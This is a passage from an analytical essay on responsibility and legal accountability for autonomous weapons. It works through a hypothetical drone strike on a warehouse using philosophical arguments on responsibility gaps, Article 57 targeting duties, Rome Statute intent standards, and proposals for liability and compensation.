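| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
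| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Most gain, some lose | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| All gain, some more than others | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |

The third policy saves more lives than the second, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before. The fourth is unequal but leaves everyone safer. Simpson and Müller think a good autonomous weapon is like the fourth policy because it removes the risk to the soldiers it replaces and reduces the risk to enemy civilians. They therefore require that the weapon endanger those civilians less than an all-human force would, and that the remaining risk be as low as technology allows.

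A lower average risk isn't enough to meet Simpson and Müller's standard, though. Suppose crewed attacks on a town would kill 10 of its 10,000 civilians, with everyone equally exposed, while drones would kill 5. But the drones' software mistakes one type of roof for a military store, so all 5 deaths are among the 500 people who live under such roofs. The average risk halves, but for those 500 it rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. That is the third policy, which Simpson and Müller reject. To meet their standard, an army would have to know which civilians its software endangers, as well as how many.

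It is also hard to tell after a strike whether a death was one of the failures the standard allowed. Simpson and Müller make this point about the malaria drug mefloquine. One patient's hallucinations don't show whether the drug causes them too often. Investigators would need records from many strikes, and an army that doesn't keep them could describe every death as an accepted failure.

Their reply answers part of Sparrow's demand. Relatives want to know who was responsible and what their reasons were, and the officials who set the standard can be named and can give their reasons, even if they did nothing blameworthy. That may not satisfy a family in the town, particularly when the enemy's government decided how much risk the family should bear.

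### Robillard's dilemma

In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, Michael Robillard (2017) argues that there is no responsibility gap, because a weapon either is an agent in the morally relevant sense or it isn't. If it isn't, the people who contributed to the harm are responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known about it and could have acted differently. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was a genuine accident, like any other malfunction. If the weapon is an agent, it is responsible itself. It may then have rights too, and making it fight our wars could be a serious wrong.

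Robillard compares the weapon's software to the rules of an institution, and argues that it makes no moral difference whether a computer or an office full of workers follows them. On this view, the machine's "decision" results from decisions by the people who made and used it. The comparison fits onboard misidentification well. If a clerk compared photographs according to written instructions and picked the bakery, we would ask who wrote the instructions and who checked them.

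Sparrow's example of child soldiers is a problem for this dilemma. A ten-year-old with a rifle is not fully responsible, but is not a mere tool either. So even if something isn't a responsible agent, it doesn't follow that whoever sent it is responsible for its actions. Robillard needs a separate reason to blame the adults who send the children.

Simpson and Müller use the example of Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children. They think Kony and his senior followers are undoubtedly responsible for the resulting killings. Giving weapons to people who lack the competence to use them is negligent, like giving a learner driver the keys and then leaving them alone. Simpson and Müller accept that killings by children can leave a responsibility gap in other circumstances. In 1993, two ten-year-old boys in Britain murdered a toddler, James Bulger. If their parents could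 not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible. This case differs from Kony's because nobody had armed the boys and sent them out to fight.

This is a good answer to Sparrow, because robots don't reach a battlefield unless someone sends them. It is most convincing when unjust killings are likely, as they were with Kony's soldiers. If a well-tested robot committed an atrocity once in ten million flights, it would be harder to call its commander negligent, and Robillard would presumably call the atrocity an accident.

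A reader commenting on Robillard's article raises a more practical difficulty. Even if someone is always responsible in principle, so many people may have shaped a learning weapon that no court could work out each person's share of the responsibility. Judging by the Minab case, this seems to be a real danger even without learning software. This danger is a reason to keep better records of who decided what, which Robillard could accept. He worries that talk of a responsibility gap discourages designers and commanders from looking for their own mistakes.

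### Risks that commanders knowingly take

Sparrow's argument about the commander depends on the strong claim that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. He admits in a footnote that this is an oversimplification, since other people may share responsibility for the circumstances. That admission weakens his argument considerably. If a manager assigns a guard with a history of violence to a hospital, and the guard beats a patient, the manager shares the blame even though the guard chose to do it.

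A commander can't control what Sparrow's robot decides, but does control whether to send it, where and for how long. Suppose two commanders send identical robots on identical missions, knowing there is a small chance of an atrocity. One robot bombs prisoners and the other doesn't. Both commanders took the same risk, and if it was reckless, both deserve blame for taking it. Blaming them for the risk avoids the unfairness that worries Sparrow, because neither commander is blamed for the robot's choice as if it were their own.

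Sparrow finds it strange to treat "smart" weapons like artillery, when their whole appeal is that they are more reliable. But a weapon can hit the right target more often than a shell does and still carry a risk that its user has to justify.

The view works only if commanders can find out what the risk is. Matthias doubts that statistics help, because the fact that 97 percent of lifts run close to their best is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but commanders need only a failure rate they can trust, measured in conditions like the ones they face. If the makers hid the rate, most of the blame is theirs. If nobody measured it, a commander who launched without asking is also at fault.

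The past behaviour of a robot that forms its own values would be a poor guide to its future behaviour, so there may be no error rate to measure. Sending such a weapon into battle would therefore be reckless. This leads to Sparrow's practical conclusion that armies should not use it, but it leaves no responsibility gap, because the people who used the weapon would be to blame.

It seems unfair to blame a commander who takes a small, well-measured risk for a good reason and is unlucky. The commander still owes an explanation, as Simpson and Müller's officials do, and an army that gives one is not treating the dead like vermin.

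### Sparrow's later argument from respect

Sparrow later put more weight on respect than on responsibility. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he concedes that the case for autonomous targeting, at least in restricted settings, is stronger than critics have usually admitted. He still defends the intuition that there is something wrong with machines killing people, because such killing fails to respect the enemy's humanity. But he thinks the strongest version of this argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is just a tool its commanders use to kill, whether using it is disrespectful depends largely on convention. Sparrow thinks even this weaker version is enough to support a ban.

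The warehouse drone is clearly a means by which people kill, so only the argument from convention could apply to it. That argument looks weak here, because most people already accept cruise missiles, which kill in much the same way. Simpson and Müller expect conventions to change for more advanced robots too, as they did for artillery. They may be right, but their prediction doesn't show that people should accept these robots.

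### Could the drone be a moral agent?

Some philosophers would challenge Sparrow's claim that it makes no sense to blame a machine. A moral agent is usually someone who can have duties and deserve praise or blame, and being one normally requires moral autonomy, which the drone lacks. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a less demanding standard that avoids questions about free will and consciousness, and John Sullins's *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* develops a related one.

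| Criterion | What it requires | Does the drone meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| *Floridi and Sanders* | | |
| Interactivity | Its state changes in response to its surroundings | Yes, it corrects for a gust of wind |
| Autonomy | It can change its state without an outside stimulus | Yes, a timer can arm the warhead |
| Adaptability | It can change the rules by which its state changes | No, its software doesn't learn |
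| *Sullins* | | |
| Autonomy | No other agent or user directly controls it | Yes, for ninety minutes |
| Intentionality | Its behaviour is so complex that we have to explain it by an intention to do good or harm | No, the stored coordinates explain it |
| Responsibility | Its behaviour makes sense only if we assume that it has a duty to others | No |

The drone fails both tests, though it comes close to passing the first. For Floridi and Sanders, the answer also depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning how much detail an observer takes into account. Someone who notices only that the drone copes better with the wind as the flight goes on might conclude that it adapts, while an engineer who has read the code would see a fixed rule for estimating the wind.

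Passing this test would not make the drone blameworthy. Floridi's *Artificial agents and their moral nature* concludes that artificial moral agents need not have free will, mental states or responsibility. A machine could therefore count as a source of moral harm while the question of whom to blame remained open. Sparrow could accept this without changing his argument.

Sullins goes further and gives both rights and responsibilities to robots that meet all three of his criteria. He argues that a robot's intentions and beliefs don't have to be real, because we can't prove that other people's are. His example is a robot nurse whose behavior makes sense only if we attribute to it the belief that it should care for its patients.

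Simon (2020), in *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots*, objects that a self-driving car would already qualify as a moral agent under Sullins's criteria. Nobody steers it remotely, its driving can help or harm people, and it has to protect its passengers and others on the road. Sullins could answer that a car's programming explains why it brakes, so we don't need to attribute a sense of duty to it. But programming also explains what the robot nurse does, at least to someone who understands the program. So either no robot meets the criteria, or whether one does depends on the observer's ignorance of its program.

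Suppose the drone broke off its attack whenever its camera detected people. This would look like mercy to the bus passengers sheltering by the warehouse, but the drone's makers would know that it stopped because a detector's score had passed a threshold. If the detector missed someone the next day, it would be absurd to put the drone on trial without asking who had set the threshold.

Erskine sets a stricter standard, which is closer to what blame requires. A moral agent must be able to reflect on its actions and evaluate its reasons for them, an ability Erskine calls "reflexive autonomy". In 2024, Erskine judged that AI systems lacked this ability and were tools of the people and states using them, and warned that treating them as moral agents would misplace responsibility. That judgement is easy to defend for a drone that follows stored coordinates, though it may eventually become harder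 to defend for more advanced systems.

### A drone that meets unexpected civilians

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024), Massimo Passamonti argues that a large class of machines can't be moral agents, using an example very similar to the late-arrival variant. A military drone is sent to destroy aircraft at an enemy base. It has learned three commitments from data: destroy military targets, minimise harm to others, and respect international law. After it approves the strike and sets its course, civilians gather near the target, presumably as human shields. The drone has to decide again, and it continues the strike until it reaches a new decision.

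Passamonti's argument relies on the halting problem, a result that goes back to a 1936 paper by Alan Turing. No program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If someone had a checker that could do this, they could write a program that runs the checker on itself, then runs forever if the checker predicts it will stop and stops if the checker predicts it will run forever. The checker would be wrong either way, so it can't exist.

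Passamonti infers that nobody could build a "Moral Checking Machine" to guarantee that the drone will reach a decision about the civilians. The drone might hit them because it was still calculating, without ever deciding to. He holds that a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances, so he concludes that the drone isn't one.

The theorem doesn't support this conclusion. It shows that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop, but engineers can often prove that a particular program will stop, and they can write one that must. For example, they could give the drone two seconds to reassess the target and make it turn away if it has no answer by then. Many neural networks also perform a fixed number of calculations on each picture, so they always finish, even if nobody understands the result. Passamonti could reply that turning away when a timer runs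 out is not a moral decision. He may be right, but a pilot who breaks off when in doubt follows much the same rule. Passamonti also assumes that people always reach a decision in time, but some freeze.

The argument also doesn't directly apply to the drone in the hypothetical. Passamonti limits it to machines that learn moral principles from data, and leaves open how far it applies to machines whose engineers build in fixed safety features. The warehouse drone is the second kind, if it has any such features at all. It doesn't get stuck in a calculation when the bus breaks down, because no one programmed it to perform one.

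Both drones attack unless something stops them. Engineers could reverse this, so that a drone attacks only after confirming that the area is clear and otherwise flies on to an empty field. That would require a better camera or a radio link, and it would let some real targets escape. These drawbacks may sometimes justify making attack the default. But people choose the default before launch, for every flight, and they can explain that choice to the families of the bus passengers.

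## The law of war and war crimes applied to the hypothetical

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out what people must do to protect civilians when they plan and carry out an attack. Someone can break one of these duties without committing a war crime, because most war crimes require a person to have intended the harm or known that it would follow. Many of the deaths in the hypothetical may involve a broken duty but no war crime.

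### What Article 57 requires

Four of the article's duties matter for the warehouse.

- *Verify the target.* Planners must do everything feasible to check that it is a military objective.
- *Take precautions.* They must take all feasible precautions, in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians.
- *Refrain.* They must not launch an attack if they can expect the incidental harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage.
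- *Cancel or suspend.* They must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive.

The first three duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Sari reports that at the conference that drafted the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria thought only senior commanders could realistically carry out these duties. The British military manual now applies them to anyone with discretion over how an attack happens, including a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. Under the British test, the commander who approves the warehouse as a target has these duties, but a technician who only copies digits may not.

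"Feasible" means practicable, given the military and humanitarian considerations at the time. The drafters rejected wording that would have made planners *ensure* that they had identified a target correctly, so a planner who does everything feasible and is still wrong has not broken the duty to verify. Countries disagree about how sure planners must be. Norway requires that the target be more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires a good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation. Sari thinks no fixed threshold would work, because the certainty planners need depends on the military advantage and on how much harm a misidentification would do. *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*, a compendium from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists legal questions for 43 battlefield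 scenarios and, by design, answers none of them.

Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information about the target, assessing how reliable it is, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one people checked. In the wrong-entry variant, the army fails only at the last task. The file describes the warehouse accurately, but the coordinates are those of an apartment block.

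In the stale-data variant, the army stops verifying too early. The British manual requires staff to keep reviewing target lists, since an enemy headquarters, for example, stops being a military objective once the unit moves elsewhere. The Danish and Norwegian manuals state that putting an object on an approved list does not complete the duty to verify it. So the approval of 20 March could not by itself justify a launch on 3 April. If the army had a surveillance drone free that evening, it should have checked the target again. If every such drone was protecting troops under fire, another check may not have been feasible, but the planners would still have had to ask whether month-old pictures were good enough to justify an attack.

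### When verification has to end

Sari argues that people who choose a particular target in advance must verify it before launch. If they choose a category of target instead, they cannot finish verifying before launch, because nobody can confirm that an object belongs to the category until the weapon has found it. On this view, the duty to verify continues after launch, and the weapon does part of the verification, as Harpy does when it compares a signal with its library.

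The ICRC holds that only people can determine whether an attack is lawful. Since nobody intervenes after an autonomous weapon is activated, the people who activate it must make every legal assessment by then. They have to be satisfied that any strike the weapon could make during its search would be lawful, wherever and whenever it happened.

Sari objects that a machine already does part of the verification when it gathers sensor data and tests a match, so the ICRC cannot separate technical tasks from legal ones as neatly as its argument requires. If people had to finish all verification before launch, no weapon that finds its own target could be lawful, and the ICRC does not believe that. In a shorter piece for the Lieber Institute, Sari adds that the ICRC also wants attackers to keep collecting information during an attack where feasible. If the attack begins at activation, as the ICRC maintains,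 often only the machine can do so.

The ICRC could reply that comparing a signal with a library is a mechanical step, like a fuse going off, and not a legal judgement. This reply is fair for radars, because a radar's signal almost settles its legal status. It is much weaker for lorries, which may be military or civilian depending on who is using them.

The disagreement matters most in practice for incidental harm. On Sari's view, nobody can weigh that harm until the weapon has found its target. The weapon must then hand control to a person, make the assessment itself, or break off whenever civilians or their property are at risk. Handing over control is slow, and current systems cannot make the assessment. On the ICRC's view, the army must use the weapon only in conditions where no possible strike would be unlawful. An army that cannot reliably make its weapons break off would do better to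 follow the ICRC.

The warehouse drone is formally outside this dispute because the ICRC excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that people defined in advance. But its advice to allow for foreseeable changes between activation and impact is useful to the drone's planners, because they need to estimate who will be at the warehouse when the warhead explodes.

### The ninety-minute flight in numbers

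In the late-arrival variant, the risk to civilians grows with the delay after launch. Suppose the site is clear at launch and civilians then arrive at random, once every six hours on average (an invented figure), and stay. The chance that at least one has arrived after *t* hours is 1 − exp(−*t*/6).

| Flight | Chance that the drone strikes after civilians arrive |
|---|---|
| 90 minutes, no link | 22% |
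| 10 minutes, no link | 3% |
| 90 minutes, with a link and an observer who notices every arrival | 0.2% |
| 90 minutes, with a link and an observer who misses 1 arrival in 10 | 2% |

The last two rows assume that the crew can call off the attack until one minute before impact and does so whenever the observer sees someone. On roughly one flight in five, the crew would then abandon the attack and the rockets would survive. Article 57 requires less caution than this, because the crew must call off an attack on a military objective only if the expected harm would be excessive.

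Without a link, the duty to cancel has almost no effect, because nobody who could learn of a change at the target can stop the strike. That does not make the drone unlawful, since nobody can recall an artillery shell either. But a shell lands within about a minute, and the chance that someone arrives in that time is only 0.3 percent. The duty to take precautions matters more here. If the army could feasibly fit a link or launch from ten minutes away, it needs a good reason for doing neither. It might have one, because a radio signal can reveal the drone and a launch site near the front exposes the crew.

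When planners estimate incidental harm, they also have to count civilians who might arrive during the flight. If an arrival would lead to ten deaths, the expected number of deaths is 2.2 for a ninety-minute flight and 0.27 for a ten-minute flight. Article 57 doesn't give a formula for comparing a chance of ten deaths with two certain deaths. But a planner who estimates zero because the site was clear at launch has underestimated the harm.

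These figures are the same whether a commander picked the warehouse, software proposed it, or the weapon is an ordinary cruise missile. The delay starts at the army's last check of the site rather than at launch, so if that check was an hour before take-off, the chance of an arrival rises to 34 percent. The formula assumes a steady rate of arrivals, but traffic on real roads varies. If workers come at seven every morning, planners should use that schedule instead of the formula.

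### What makes a killing a war crime

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, defines several war crimes that could apply to a strike like this. They include intentionally directing an attack against civilians, wilful killing (which the treaty calls murder in a civil war), and launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive incidental harm.

McDougall (2019), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*, explains that the mental element under the Rome Statute is both intent and knowledge, unless a crime's definition provides otherwise. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. In the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, the International Criminal Court took this awareness to require "virtual certainty". A planner who accepts a 22 percent chance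 that civilians will arrive falls far short of that standard.

The same is probably true of a commander who sends a drone to hunt for launchers in a town, accepting the 57 percent chance in the earlier example that it will attack a civilian vehicle. The attack would still be unlawful. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if people activate a weapon where they can reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. McDougall also thinks there is "a good chance" of a conviction for wilful killing or murder if a commander knew that a weapon could not reliably recognise civilians and sent it to a crowded area. That view is hard to reconcile with a standard of virtual certainty, unless the weapon is so unreliable, or the place so crowded, that civilian deaths are practically inevitable.

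Recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, would cover such a commander more easily. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda accepted it for some crimes, but the Rome Statute generally does not. Bo expects the law to move towards a risk-based test, in which courts would ask what harm the users of a weapon could foresee. That test would cover commanders who ignore known dangers without wanting anyone to die. It would be hard to apply, because commanders lawfully risk civilians' lives in every war and judges would have to decide afterwards which risks were unjustified.

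An honest mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. Someone who believed the warehouse held only rockets did not intend to attack families. The belief does not have to be reasonable, though judges may doubt that anyone sincerely held an absurd one. A planner who fails to recheck an old file can therefore breach the duty to verify without committing a crime.

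Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable if they knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. As Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) points out, the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate. A drone cannot form intent, so it cannot commit a crime, and no commander can punish it. The technician is a subordinate, but an innocent slip is not a crime. The doctrine would apply if he had deliberately entered the apartment block as the target and the commander had ignored warnings about him.

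Peter Margulies proposes extending command responsibility to cover machines. Commanders would have to show "dynamic diligence", for example by limiting how far and how long a weapon may operate and by reviewing its results often. McDougall doubts that this would add much, because a commander who ignored clear warnings could probably be charged as a perpetrator anyway, and one who had no warnings would escape liability even under the revised doctrine.

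### Who could answer for each variant

People can face legal consequences without being war criminals. Military discipline, such as a reprimand or dismissal, can punish carelessness. Under civil liability, a court orders someone to pay the victims. Under state responsibility, a state that breaks international law must make reparation. The table applies to an international war in which nobody wanted to kill civilians and the developers work for a private company.

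| Variant | Planner | Data-entry operator | Commander | Software developer | Manufacturer | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry | Discipline if they skipped a check | Discipline if careless | Discipline if nobody had to check entries | Nothing | Nothing | Responsible if it omitted feasible checks |
| Stale data | Discipline if they could have looked again | Nothing | Discipline for launching on an old file | Nothing | Nothing | Responsible if a new look was feasible |
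| Late arrival | Discipline if they ignored a foreseeable risk | Nothing | Discipline if they ignored a foreseeable risk | Nothing | Nothing | Responsible if a safer method was feasible |
| Navigation failure | Discipline if they ignored known jamming | Nothing | Discipline if they ignored known jamming | Civil claim in theory | Civil claim in theory | Responsible if it ignored known jamming |
| Onboard misidentification | Discipline if they ignored test results | Nothing | Discipline, or a crime after repeated errors | Civil claim in theory | Civil claim in theory | Responsible if it ignored test results |
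| Expected deaths | Crime if they knew the harm was clearly excessive | Nothing | Crime if they knew the harm was clearly excessive | Nothing | Nothing | Responsible if it should have expected excessive harm |

In the wrong-entry variant, the technician did not mean to hit the apartment block, and carelessness is not enough for a war crime. That could change if the drone had a communications link and he noticed the error ten minutes after launch but kept quiet to protect his career. He would then know that civilians were about to die while he could still prevent it.

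In the stale-data variant, nobody believed that families were in the warehouse, so everyone has the defence of honest mistake. An officer who had read and believed a report that the families had moved in would not have that defence. This is why it matters whether anyone at Minab saw the analyst's 2019 note.

The ICRC says that users of precision-guided weapons need to understand how the guidance system works to judge whether an attack is lawful when the enemy is interfering with the guidance. Although those weapons are not autonomous, the same point applies to the navigation failure.

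A single misidentification by the drone's software is probably an accident if the tests were sound. But if a programming error makes a weapon attack indiscriminately, McDougall thinks anyone who keeps using it after the error becomes apparent is likely to have the intent and knowledge that a war crime requires. Human Rights Watch asks whether an error by one robot would put a commander on notice about others of the same model. It should if they run the same software, because they are likely to share the defect.

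On the stated facts, only the expected-deaths variant can involve a crime, because the planners knew that the caretaker's family would die. They are guilty only if they also knew that the harm was clearly excessive. The harm probably was not clearly excessive if they expected the enemy to fire the rockets at a city the next morning, but it might have been if the warehouse held a dozen rusting rockets and no launchers. McDougall notes that the Rome Statute contains no crime of disproportionate attack in a civil war, so prosecutors would need a different charge there.

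Developers are hard to prosecute unless they acted on purpose. If one secretly programmed the drone to attack homes, a court could convict that developer of committing the crime through the unsuspecting crew. Otherwise, prosecutors face the obstacles that Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack describe in work that McDougall discusses. A war crime must be connected with an armed conflict, but developers usually finish their code before the war begins. To be guilty of assisting a crime, a developer must have acted for the purpose of making it easier. There must also be a crime to assist, and an innocent mistake by the crew is not one.

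The manufacturer's liability is mainly a matter of national law. Human Rights Watch found that US law blocks claims against weapons manufacturers, even though it is unusually favourable to plaintiffs in general. A contractor is immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the company did not hide a known danger. Courts also reject claims that arise from combat. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the passengers' heirs could not sue the US government, and the maker of the ship's air-defence weapon was immune too.

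If the company had no immunity, the family in the farmhouse would have a better case than the victims Human Rights Watch had in mind. Human Rights Watch argues that a civilian's death does not prove an autonomous weapon was defective, because the law of war allows some incidental deaths. But this drone was supposed to fly to a warehouse and flew to a farmhouse, so it plainly did not do what its makers intended. The company could still blame the jamming, and the family would need experts to answer that claim.

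A state can be responsible without anyone proving intent. Additional Protocol I makes each side responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable for compensation where the case demands it. But a civilian's death does not by itself prove that the state broke its duty to verify the target, because that duty only requires the state to make an effort. Victims also have few courts where they can bring such a claim. The United States described its payments to the families after the Belgrade bombing as voluntary.

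### Is there an accountability gap?

Human Rights Watch argued in 2015 that fully autonomous weapons would leave a gap in accountability and that states should ban them partly for this reason. Its argument concerns weapons that choose their own targets. If such a weapon unexpectedly attacked civilians, the operator would lack criminal intent, command responsibility would not apply, and immunity would defeat civil claims. When a human soldier commits a crime, a court can convict the soldier even if the commander had no warning, but a machine could commit the same acts repeatedly before anyone had a duty to stop it. Human Rights Watch also doubts that armies would limit these weapons to safe uses. Defenders of cluster munitions used to describe lawful attacks in empty deserts, but even generally responsible armies used the munitions widely in populated areas.

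McDougall accepts that a gap could exist. Some lawyers argue that it can't, because deploying an unpredictable weapon is already illegal. McDougall replies that an army could test a weapon thoroughly, deploy it lawfully and still see it do something nobody foresaw, because no test covers every situation.

But McDougall denies that the gap is a reason for a ban. States normally prohibit conduct before making it a crime, and every crime in the Rome Statute that concerns a particular weapon rests on an earlier prohibition. If armies had to give up anything that can unlawfully kill civilians without anyone being convicted, they would have to give up human soldiers too. States can also change the criminal law if they want somebody to answer for these deaths. On this view, they first have to decide whether they can tolerate the risk that remains after careful testing.

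The comparison with human soldiers is a good reply for honest mistakes, and Heller makes a similar one, but it is less convincing for massacres. A court can try a soldier who shoots prisoners, but there may be nobody to try if a machine does so unforeseeably. McDougall is also rather quick to say that states could amend the law, despite finding serious faults, in the same article, with most of the amendments others have proposed.

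Human Rights Watch's argument hardly applies to the warehouse drone. In most rows of the table, the planners, the technician and the commander are not criminally guilty because they did not intend to kill civilians or know that they would. For the same reason, a pilot who bombed the same apartment block using the same wrong coordinates would not be guilty either.

### Proposals that do not depend on intent

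Several scholars would require less than intent. Neha Jain would make the commander who authorises a weapon's use criminally liable for failing to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk, if the failure was a gross departure from reasonable care. Geoffrey Corn would hold the officials who bought the weapon and put it into service accountable for testing failures they could have foreseen. Jain's test suits the hypothetical better, because a drone can pass every test and still be a bad choice for a ninety-minute flight to a busy road. McDougall rightly objects that neither proposal closes the gap, since civilians can die even when everyone has taken proper care. However, it is not obvious that a criminal court should punish anyone in such a case.

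Hin-Yan Liu goes further and would make it a crime to bring autonomous weapons onto the battlefield at all, just as it is a crime to use child soldiers. Prosecutors would not have to prove carelessness. McDougall replies that this would amount to a ban on the weapons.

Bo's emphasis on people who fail to supervise or stop a weapon would help assign responsibility only where someone could have intervened. Because no one had a link to the warehouse drone, the omission would have to come earlier, such as failing to check the site before launch.

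Other proposals would compensate victims without requiring that anyone be found guilty. Under a no-fault scheme, like those for people injured by vaccines, victims would only have to prove that the weapon harmed them. Human Rights Watch rejects this as a substitute for accountability because it condemns nobody, and doubts that many governments would agree to it. Rebecca Crootof has proposed a system of "war torts" in which states would pay for civilian harm from lawful as well as unlawful acts. The bus passengers' families would then receive money even if the planners had done everything right.

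Such payments could also change how armies plan. Suppose a state had to pay $1 million for each civilian death. In the example with ten deaths per arrival, compensation would average about $2.2 million for a ninety-minute flight and about $270,000 for a ten-minute flight. The army could spend nearly $2 million per flight on getting closer and still save money. A rich state might pay and keep launching from far away, so the duty to take precautions would still be necessary.
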